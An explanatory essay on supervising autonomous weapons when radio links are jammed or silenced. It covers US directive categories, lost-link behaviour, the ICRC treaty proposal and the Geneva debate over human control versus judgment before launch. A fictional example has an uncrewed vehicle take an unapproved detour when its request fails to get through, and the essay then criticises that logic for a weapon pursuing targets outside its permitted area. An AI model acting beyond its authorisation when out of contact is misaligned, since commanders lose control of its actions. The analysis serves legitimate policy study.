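# Human oversight of autonomous weapons when communications are jammed or radio silence is kept

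## Supervising a weapon over a radio link: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some designs are decades old, such as the guns warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Militaries are now fielding many more uncrewed armed machines, among them aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Some of these can carry out most or all of an attack using their own sensors and software. A person usually supervises them from a distance by radio, watching what the machine's sensors pick up and sending it commands, including the command to stop.

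Radio contact is easily lost in war, because an enemy can jam it with noise and a force often switches off its own transmitters to hide its position. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most of their future operations will have poor connectivity or none, and names jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as possible causes. Supervisors can see and do the least under these conditions, yet the conditions are a large part of why militaries want autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, says such weapons could let a force keep operating where links are degraded or denied and older systems might not work.

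### The link, and how it goes quiet

A control link has two halves. The downlink carries video, radar tracks, and the weapon's position and fuel level to the supervisor, and the uplink carries the supervisor's commands to the weapon. Either half can fail while the other works. If only the uplink fails, the supervisor can watch an attack but can't intervene. A supervisor who loses only the downlink can still order the weapon to stop, but has no current information to show whether there is a reason to.

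Jamming means transmitting noise or other strong signals on the frequencies a link uses, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the real message. Jamming affects receivers, and the uplink's receiver is on the weapon, often deep in enemy territory, so commands may fail to arrive while the operator still receives video. Links also break without jamming. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as causes alongside electronic warfare.

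Under emissions control, or EMCON, a commander limits the force's own radio and radar transmissions so that the enemy cannot use them to locate it. A radio signal spreads well beyond its intended receiver, and an enemy with a suitable antenna can detect it without decoding it. Bearings from two such antennas some distance apart give the transmitter's position, which is enough to aim a missile. Israel's Harpy drone is one of the threats that EMCON guards against. According to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022), the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then flies into the source. The Harpy targets radars, but a radio that transmits often enough can be found in the same way.

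A warship under strict EMCON can often keep receiving video from a drone without transmitting, because receiving gives away very little. The drone's own transmissions may expose the drone, however, so a commander may silence them too. A supervisor whose link the enemy has jammed may have no way to stop an attack, whereas one under EMCON can break silence to stop it, at the risk of revealing the ship's position.

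### One attack, stage by stage

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a brigade sends a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target, towards a road where the staff expect enemy armour. The drone's camera picks up a warm shape on the road (detection). The operator or the software works out that the shape is an enemy tank and not a tractor (identification). The next step is the decision to attack it now, within the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may fight. Release commits the weapon to the attack, as when a bomber drops its bomb or a loitering munition starts its dive. In the seconds before impact, onboard steering called terminal guidance can hold the weapon on its target, and some designs still allow the operator to call off the attack.

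People in the field describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack before it happens. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that can attack unless that person stops it. Out of the loop means that nobody acts after launch, although someone decided to launch the weapon and chose where to use it and what target description to give it.

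| Stage | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | No person after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator or weapon finds the object | Weapon finds it; supervisor may be watching | Weapon finds it |
| Identification | Operator confirms what it is, often with help from software | Weapon classifies it; supervisor can check | Weapon classifies it |
| Decision | Operator approves this attack | Weapon decides; supervisor can veto | Weapon decides, within limits set before launch |
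| Release | Follows only after approval | Goes ahead unless the supervisor objects | Goes ahead |
| Impact | Weapon may steer itself; on some designs the operator can abort | Weapon steers itself; on some designs the supervisor can abort | Nobody can call it off |

The effect of a broken link depends mainly on what the weapon does when its supervisor doesn't answer. A weapon with a person in the loop needs that person's approval to attack, so jamming leaves it waiting. The same jamming leaves a weapon with a person on the loop free to fire, because it doesn't need approval, unless its designers have programmed it to hold back.

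### The three categories in US policy

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. Much of the debate borrows its terms from the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No new version appears to be public as of early December.

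Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a sub-type designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

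A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify objects, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. These functions cover nearly every row of the table. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack, and does not need to stay in contact afterwards. The department classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. For these it relies on tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The operator can therefore choose a target minutes before impact, with no radio link in between.

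The department counts the operator as selecting the target if the choice is no broader than a "specific target group", a discrete set such as one particular formation of enemy tanks or one particular flotilla. A general class of target is too broad, and so is a type, such as a given model of tank. A weapon sent after any tank of that model selects the target itself, so it is autonomous.

The line is clear in writing but can be unclear during a mission. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds the directive unclear on whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and thinks that such a search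 would arguably break the chain of human judgment. The problem is small when the link works, since an operator can look at the scattered tanks and choose again. Without a link, either the original choice is treated as covering what the drones find, or the drones return to base.

The department's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a "human in the loop", a phrase the directive does not use, and it can cover decisions taken well before an attack. Senior officers have publicly described rules that did not exist. Allen's CSIS article quotes an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons, who said in 2021 that existing policy obliged a person to authorise the engagement, and a four-star general who believed much the same about lethal force against people.

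The Congressional Research Service nevertheless matches the two vocabularies, with "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for autonomous ones. This works as a rough guide, but it hides the fact that the department already counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A supervised weapon that loses its link therefore stays in the same category but no longer has supervision. The department also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and it expects supervisors to be able to step in when a weapon fails. A distant supervisor cannot do so if the link itself has failed. The directive has a separate provision for engagements that stop going to plan, which belongs with the discussion of orders fixed before launch.

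### Which weapons, and how much supervision

Small attack drones mostly have several people in the loop. In Ukraine, Bondar and Mande of CSIS count three to six people for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which its pilot flies through a live video feed. The pilot works with someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande describe the radio link as a tether that the drone needs to fly, navigate, identify its target and fire. If the link is cut, most such drones fall or drift off course.

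Manufacturers have been shortening the part of the flight that needs a radio link. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could chase a target the operator had already selected even after the data link dropped, though operators flew the weapon until the final dive. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The hardware may be identical in both cases, with only a setting or a standing order determining the operator's role, so an outsider could not tell which applies by looking at the drone.

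The most autonomous weapons attack without human supervision. The Harpy has done so against radars since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has also described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator. How far that is true in practice is uncertain. The CSIS paper is inconsistent, stating in one place that nobody has fielded full end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

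Uncrewed combat aircraft are larger, and many of them return from their missions. A pilot and a sensor operator control the best-known older type, the American MQ-9 Reaper, over a satellite link and fire its missiles themselves. The US Air Force is also developing jets to accompany crewed fighters. These are meant to fly themselves and take tasks from a person, so the link mostly carries tasks rather than steering commands.

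Uncrewed boats also mostly depend on a continuous link. One exception, in navigation, is the US Navy's prototype Sea Hunter, which Klare (2023) describes as able to cross open seas for months without a crew. Navigating on its own does not make a vessel an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which concerns only the selection and engagement of targets. Such a boat can still need a person's approval for every shot.

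Supervised autonomy is oldest and least disputed in ship and base defences. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, and a salvo may bring more targets than a crew could approve one by one, so the crew switches the system on and watches. The Department of Defense exempts such weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, provided that an operator supervises them and that they fire at equipment and not at people. They are a poor model for a distant drone, because the supervisor of a ship's gun normally sits aboard the same ship and is connected to the gun by cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The comparison is closer when the defending weapon is somewhere else and connects to the base over a network, which the exemption also allows.

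### When contact ends

Designers of any uncrewed platform have to decide its lost-link behaviour, meaning what it will do when it loses contact with its operator. It can circle and wait for the signal to return, fly home, land, destroy itself, or carry on with the mission. For an unarmed scout, the choice mostly affects whether the owner gets the machine back, but a loitering munition that carries on may kill the crew of a tank that no person has seen.

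Opinion on that last option is divided three ways. One camp holds that a person must be able to stop each attack, so a weapon out of contact should not begin one. Another holds that a commander's judgment before launch can be enough, if the limits on the weapon are tight and it stays within them. The third holds that losing the link is a reason to give weapons more freedom to act, because otherwise the enemy could stop them by jamming. All three accept that people should answer for the use of force, but they disagree about what a person must still be able to do once contact is lost.

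## The view that a person must be able to stop each attack

In its simplest form, the view is that a person must be able to halt an attack for as long as it can still be stopped, and that a weapon that loses contact must not begin another. Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots (a campaign of some 270 civil society organisations) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, all argue for something close to this. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*). The demand is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force.

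Definitions of the phrase differ in ways that matter once a link fails. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists several components: operators must understand how the weapon works and be able to intervene, the weapon must be predictable and reliable, and commanders must limit its area, operating time and types of target. The list leaves open whether tight limits can make up for a lost ability to intervene. Human Rights Watch's review of the Pentagon's 2023 directive points towards a stricter reading, preferring "control" to the directive's "judgment" because control covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to keep a weapon from doing harm. A commander whose link has failed may have judged well before launch but can no longer physically intervene.

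Some people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" don't ask that a person be able to stop each attack. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli would secure it "through various means and at different stages", from development to use.

### Approving attacks and vetoing them

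The stricter version of the view requires a person to approve every attack. The looser version lets the weapon attack under supervision, provided that the supervisor can abort. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants approval to be the norm, on the ground that supervisors under time pressure end up rubber-stamping the machine's choices. (The evidence for that comes later, with the studies of supervision.)

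A supervised weapon can keep attacking after its link fails, so the looser version needs an extra rule forbidding new engagements while the weapon is out of contact.

The looser version is more demanding in one respect, though. A person can approve a target and then fire a missile that nobody can recall. Requiring that someone be able to abort the attack right up to impact would rule out such missiles, and ordinary artillery shells too. Supporters avoid this result by applying the rule only to weapons that choose their own targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already chosen.

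### The facts can change before impact

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The ICRC argues that each of these duties calls for human judgment about particular circumstances, which can change between launch and strike. A civilian truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once that use has ended. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to aim it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender.

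Attackers must also do what is feasible to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution alone. This duty is the best legal ground for requiring that a person be able to stop each attack, but under jamming it may not be feasible to do so, since the commander may not know the attack should stop or have any way to stop it. The ICRC responds that if another weapon would have let someone intervene, and using it was feasible, the law may have required the commander to choose it.

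Most of the legal argument supports limits on the weapon more than a veto over each attack. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, because no person assesses it afterwards. The user must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. Nobody could be sure of that for a week over a city. A commander might be for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, with enemy warships as the only permitted targets. It is harder on land, because civilians may come close to a target after launch, as when a bus pulls up beside a tank.

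### Someone has to answer for the attack

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch explains that anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill unlawfully is probably liable already, but that there is a gap in liability when a weapon kills unlawfully and nobody intended or foresaw it. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them, but an operator may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, and cannot punish a machine. Suing the manufacturer is unlikely to help in the United States, where the law generally shields defence contractors.

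Although its paper otherwise sets accountability aside, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it. If that is right, the accountability gap comes from weapons whose behaviour the user can't predict, and the remedy is to ban those and restrict the rest. A live veto adds a second person who can answer for the attack, but blaming that person is fair only if they had time to intervene and enough information to see why they should. A supervisor who had three seconds and a frozen picture would be blamed for an attack they couldn't control.

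### Killing on a machine's classification

Human Rights Watch also argues from human dignity, an objection that would hold even if the weapon never made a mistake. The argument is that a machine cannot grasp what a life is worth, has no compassion to restrain it, and picks people out by proxies such as heat, weight or sound. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation". Human Rights Watch quotes the late Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on executions, who wrote in 2013 that "a human being somewhere has to take the decision to initiate lethal force" and take responsibility for each life lost.

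An artillery crew that shells a map reference also kills people whom nobody has considered as individuals, and a shell has no more compassion than an autonomous weapon. The dignity argument therefore depends on the further premise that it is worse for a weapon to select a person by sensor profile than for a commander to choose a place where people will die. People who reject that premise will see only a risk of error, which better software could reduce.

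The argument gives little support to a veto, even for those who accept it, because the machine still classifies the victim and chooses to attack when a supervisor watches and doesn't intervene. Requiring a person to approve each attack is a better answer, and a ban on targeting people is better still. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want that ban however closely the weapons are supervised. Peter Maurer, Spoljaric's predecessor, based it on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as well as on law. The ban doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a weapon that may attack only vehicles can still kill a tank's crew because of how it classified the tank.

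### Stopping a repeated mistake

The remaining, practical argument is that a supervisor can stop weapons from repeating an error. Suppose a force launches 20 loitering munitions whose shared software mistakes a common type of grain lorry for a rocket launcher. A supervisor who sees the first strike go wrong can call off the other 19. Without a link, all 20 may make the same error, because copies of one program tend to fail in the same way.

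Americans for Responsible Innovation gives reasons to expect such errors. Software trained on examples can become unreliable without warning when conditions differ from its training data. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, was trained on imagery of Afghanistan and was of little use over Ukraine at the start of Russia's invasion, until it was trained on local images. Enemies can also cause failures on purpose. Researchers have made image-recognition software misidentify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on the stop sign. An enemy able to jam the link may well be laying decoys too, so the weapon is likely to lose human supervision when it is most vulnerable to deception.

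The most direct argument for letting a person veto each attack as it happens is that limits fixed before launch cannot respond to a mistake nobody foresaw. A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage, but the weapon may reach the cap before anyone knows something is wrong. A stop command sent after the first strike comes too late for its victims, and it depends on a supervisor being able to see that they were the wrong target.

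### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty with two prohibitions and five kinds of limit. It says these rules are close to what militaries already do, since most autonomous weapons today attack objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians, and almost all have a supervisor who can intervene. It notes that mines are an exception. The right-hand column below gives the likely effect of a broken link on each rule, and is not part of the proposal.

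| Rule | What it would require | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | No weapon whose working and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain; the ICRC expects many that use machine learning, and some swarms, to fail this test | No effect |
| Ban on targeting people | No weapon designed or used to attack people directly | No effect |
| Limit on targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Holds if the weapon classifies correctly |
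| Limits on duration and area | A bounded time and place of operation | Hold if the weapon can keep time and knows where it is |
| Limit on scale | Among other things, a cap on the number of engagements | Holds for one weapon; a swarm may lose its shared count |
| Limit on situations | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Rests on what the commander knew at launch |
| Supervision | A person able to supervise, intervene in time and deactivate, "to the maximum extent feasible"; where this is not feasible, an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism | Supervision ends and only the mechanism remains |

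The last row is the closest the proposal comes to a rule for lost contact, and it is weaker than a ban on new engagements. In the law of war, "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and jamming can make supervision impossible. The weapon must then be able to destroy or disable itself, but the ICRC does not say that it must do so when the link drops. The backup is meant to switch the weapon off when it no longer serves "the military purpose for which it was launched". A jammed munition that is still searching for the tanks it was sent to find would serve that purpose. On a plain reading, then, the proposal allows a weapon to keep attacking after it loses contact, if it stays within all the other limits.

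The ICRC used to take a firmer position, asking for effective supervision and timely intervention without mentioning feasibility (reprinted in ICRC, 2022). The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, an older precedent that the 2026 paper cites, is firmer still. It banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. Requiring a loitering munition to become harmless within a set time of losing its link would come much closer to the rule this camp is known for. Campaigners' language leaves less room for exceptions than the ICRC's does. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026), for example, calls meaningful human control "a non-negotiable standard".

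### A minimum in American law

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee an operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay. The group also wants developers to document a system's training data and known failures before the military awards a contract.

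One reason to prefer a statute is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as it is now doing. Human Rights Watch, which also calls for national law or policy, objects that senior officials can waive the directive's reviews "in cases of urgent military need" and that the directive does not bind the CIA. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that Congress will find it harder to insist on changes once the military has bought a weapon and built its tactics around it.

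The five-second figure is open to doubt. It rests partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the surrounding traffic. According to the group, people understand almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds and continue to gain useful understanding until about seven. Yet the group also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. It defends five seconds only as a minimum that makes oversight possible but does not guarantee it.

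The law has a bigger weakness under jamming, because a pause achieves nothing if the operator never receives the request. Read literally, the law would then forbid the attack unless a commander had waived the rule. A commander who expected jamming would have good reason to waive it before launch.

### What the rule costs the side that is jammed

The hardest objection to answer is that the rule would let an enemy stop the weapons by jamming them, without having to shoot them down. An enemy that ignored the rule could also keep using its own weapons when jammed. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes much of this. It calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, which in that situation makes the difference between "a platform that continues its mission and one that goes inert".

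One option is for a weapon that is out of contact to withdraw. A reusable aircraft can fly home and try again later. A small loitering munition often can't, so its owner loses the munition and the chance to attack. That loss is tolerable on a raid, but it could be disastrous for troops trying to stop an armoured assault.

Holding fire works when the interruption is short. It works best under radio silence, since the commander can choose to end it. Under steady jamming, a drone that circles while waiting for contact only uses up its fuel.

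A force can also pick weapons that don't need a radio link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect, and a fire-and-forget missile needs no link once a person has chosen its target. The ICRC's reading of the duty to take precautions supports this argument legally, but only where such a weapon could do the job. Mobile missile launchers far behind the front are a hard case for this view, because they may be beyond the cable's reach and a person can't choose a target that nobody has found yet.

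The last reply, which Human Rights Watch makes openly, is to accept the military disadvantage. The Pentagon's directive specifies that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", and Human Rights Watch answers that never engaging may be the right result for a weapon without meaningful human control. States accepted similar disadvantages when they gave up blinding lasers and, in most cases, anti-personnel mines. The ICRC admits that some military powers have kept their mines because they won't give them up before their potential enemies do, and the same reluctance is likely with autonomous weapons. The disadvantage would be smallest for attacks that can wait and greatest for troops under attack, and even the American proposal for a five-second minimum exempts defences that have no time to spare.

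## The view that human judgment before launch is enough

People who think human judgment before launch is enough believe oversight belongs in the decision to use the weapon. If a commander has judged the target, place and timing well, and tests have shown that the weapon keeps to its limits, they argue, it matters much less whether anyone can reach the weapon in flight. Jamming deprives the commander of information and the chance to change their mind, but it doesn't make the attack irresponsible.

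Supporters of this view argue that armed forces already fire homing missiles and torpedoes that nobody can recall, and few people think that wrong in itself. The law of war binds the people who plan and order attacks. Commanders also send human subordinates out of contact, with orders that state the aim and leave the method open. They conclude that a commander who knows how a weapon behaves, what is in the area and how long the weapon will be active can be held responsible for the result, with or without a communications link.

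Horowitz (2025) clearly defends this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, would now drop talk of people "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Horowitz argues that these terms suggest a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

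Horowitz imagines an air battle in which communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches a missile, which switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and flies into it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz compares it to the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that US fighters already carry, but says the imagined missile has a smarter seeker. Torpedoes are a similar precedent, because since the Second World War some have homed on a ship's noise and could not be called back, although operators can steer many modern ones through a trailing wire.

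These weapons are good evidence that losing the ability to stop an attack doesn't always make the attack wrong. They are weaker evidence about weapons that search for their own targets. A pilot who fires an AIM-120 has normally picked out an aircraft first, and the missile's flight is over within minutes. If the pilot instead fires Horowitz's missile into an area where enemy aircraft are expected, the missile selects the target, which is a bigger change than improving the seeker.

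Delegates at this year's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons spent hours on this distinction, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. The understanding that the chair eventually read out (United Nations transcript, 4 September) matches the Pentagon's. Under both, a weapon that finds its own targets within a class counts as autonomous, even if a person chose the class.

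The precedents for weapons that wait or search for targets are less reassuring. China's delegate noted that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators can't fix the moment of engagement in advance. Mines are one example, and they can keep killing long after the reason for laying them has passed. The Harpy is a better precedent for the view that judgment before launch is enough, because it searches only for radars.

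Horowitz accepts that some cases are harder than the missile. One is a future uncrewed jet ordered to find and shoot down enemy bombers. Once its software had passed the Pentagon's tests, the commander would be responsible for the mission. An autonomous tank is harder still because of the variety of things it could encounter, and Horowitz expects it to need close oversight and a narrow mission. As a rule of thumb, autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

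### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

The legal part of the argument starts from the commander's conduct. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, quoted in *The Combatant's Stance*, wrote in 2013 that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright, while others would be unlawful only if someone used them unlawfully. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future weapons, and that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care.

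The US government has built its diplomacy on this reasoning. In March its delegates in Geneva refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations replied that the phrase was too weak to protect civilians. Israel and Russia had also opposed the compromise term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

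Part of the objection is practical. Horowitz says "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the American position, adds two arguments that US delegates keep making: a fixed standard would handicap a force whose enemies ignored it, and no single threshold could suit every weapon. A system defending against drones, for instance, may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

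The US delegate argued on 1 September that people who plan or carry out attacks have a legal duty to reach certain good-faith judgments, using what they know at that moment. In this view, control is how people carry out those judgments. It can be indirect or automated, and people can set it up before the weapon is used, as they have done with automated weapons for decades. The delegate's reasoning treats neither "control" nor "judgment" as a separate legal standard.

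Much of this is persuasive. Even the ICRC told delegates that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session. The ICRC said people must instead control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Stop Killer Robots also accepted that its standard "does not mean constant direct control".

Pakistan's delegate explained the remaining disagreement well by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander could take every care, and so comply with a rule that required only care, yet still launch a weapon that nobody was able to keep within the plan.

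A view that puts all the oversight before launch needs a firm requirement that people make the judgment, and the American position is weak on this point. The chair's draft allowed indirect control provided that people had determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that it would comply with the law. The US delegate objected that existing law requires no specific determination of compliance and that making one isn't always practical. Israel worried that the wording might demand a determination for every use. The United States does accept that people must make good-faith judgments about an attack, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

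### A missile or a subordinate?

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves them to work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back some 150 years to the Prussian army and describes it as NATO's overarching philosophy of command today. A company commander whose radio fails is supposed to carry on within the superior's intent, and the superior still answers for the operation. Supporters of the view argue that if armies accept this arrangement with people, they can accept it with machines.

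Losing contact with a soldier is tolerable because soldiers can use their own judgment and are legally responsible for what they do, and the comparison with autonomous weapons leaves this out. A lieutenant who reaches a village and finds it full of refugees can see that the order no longer fits. The lieutenant is also bound by law, and a court can punish one who ignores it. A loitering munition has only its sensors, its software and any limits someone gave it.

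The two analogies also have different consequences for blame. A commander who orders a missile strike is directly responsible for it, but is liable for a subordinate's crimes only if the commander failed to prevent or punish them. If the law treated the weapon as a subordinate, the commander's liability would therefore be weaker, and no one else would become responsible.

Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, argues that lawyers can't simply apply rules made for other entities to autonomous weapons, and that new law has to supplement those rules. A shorter article in Just Security suggests that the best analogy may be an animal, such as the dogs that armies trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under tanks. A dog acts independently and training can change its behavior, but nobody can teach it the law of war or try it for a crime. However,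 there is hardly any law on animal combatants that could be adapted for autonomous weapons.

Supporters of this view would do better to compare autonomous weapons only to missiles, rather than to lieutenants as well. Missiles are acceptable because the person who fires one can foresee roughly what it will do. The more freedom a weapon has to interpret its orders, the more it resembles a subordinate and the harder its behavior is to foresee. Supporters can't claim that the same weapon has a lieutenant's freedom of action and leaves the person who launches it as accountable as a missile would.

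### The "meaningful human command" model

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to follow attentively. Devitt borrowed the idea from medicine, where a patient uses an advance care directive to set out which treatments to give or withhold once they can no longer decide. Commanders would prepare by working with the system in trials and exercises. Simulations would slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones, so that people could think each one through before deciding what to authorise.

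Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for human judgment before launch to suffice. The medical comparison is also incomplete, because a doctor at the bedside can read the patient's directive and ask whether it fits the situation, but nobody can do that for a weapon out of contact.

Hepworth and colleagues, three of them at Australian universities and one at RAND Australia, use the phrase differently, because they want to bring machines into mission command itself. They would replace live supervision with training and certification for the type of mission, a statement of intent that the machine can process, limits on its authority, conditions under which it must report back, and a record for people to check afterwards. They argue that a weapon that depends on constant supervision gives the enemy a link to attack.

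Their example is fictional, and the uncrewed vehicle in it doesn't attack anyone. A loitering munition wounds a soldier, aircraft can't come forward, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly covered one. The vehicle has orders to put concealment ahead of speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if any deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this during the detour and approves.

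The team uses this story and recent advances in AI to revise R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of which mission-command principles apply to machines.

| Principle | What it means between people | Bunker's assessment | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Each side relies on the other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem, purpose and risks alike | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
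| Commander's intent | Purpose, method and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | The result to reach, without the steps | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting without new orders, within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing risks and taking some | Yes | Yes |

Trust doesn't transfer because a commander can have confidence in the vehicle, but the vehicle can't trust the commander. The upgrades elsewhere in the table are hard to believe on this evidence, since the story in which the machine performs well was written for the paper. The paper also says that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding.

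The detour also shows a problem with using limits fixed before launch as oversight. Carrying on was sensible for an ambulance. But suppose the vehicle is a loitering munition and the obstacle is a tank column that has driven out of the permitted area. By the same logic, the weapon would follow the column, because the commander wanted the tanks destroyed and didn't answer. The commander could approve the ambulance's detour late because a detour does no lasting harm. One measure in the Geneva draft would have ruled out this unapproved pursuit by requiring a person to authorise changes to the mission's parameters.

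Two further statements by Hepworth and colleagues weaken the model as a defence of judgment before launch. They list communication between commander and robot as necessary for mission command, although the model is supposed to help when communication fails. They also say their approach doesn't try to predict what the machine will do, because prediction may not always be possible. But a commander who can't predict what the weapon will do can't vouch for it as this camp requires. In practice, the model is closer to the case for giving weapons more freedom when they lose contact.

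### When the judgment goes stale

The main objection, which Ireland's delegate stated in Geneva, is that the gap between the human judgment and the use of force widens the longer a weapon operates, so a decision made once before activation becomes "progressively less meaningful". A larger area or a wider variety of targets has a similar effect. A commander might have just seen drone footage of a crossroads with two air-defence vehicles and no civilians. That footage would be a sound basis for letting a weapon attack air-defence vehicles there for the next ten minutes. It would be a much weaker basis for allowing attacks across the surrounding district that afternoon, and weaker still if the target list also included supply lorries, which look much like civilian ones.

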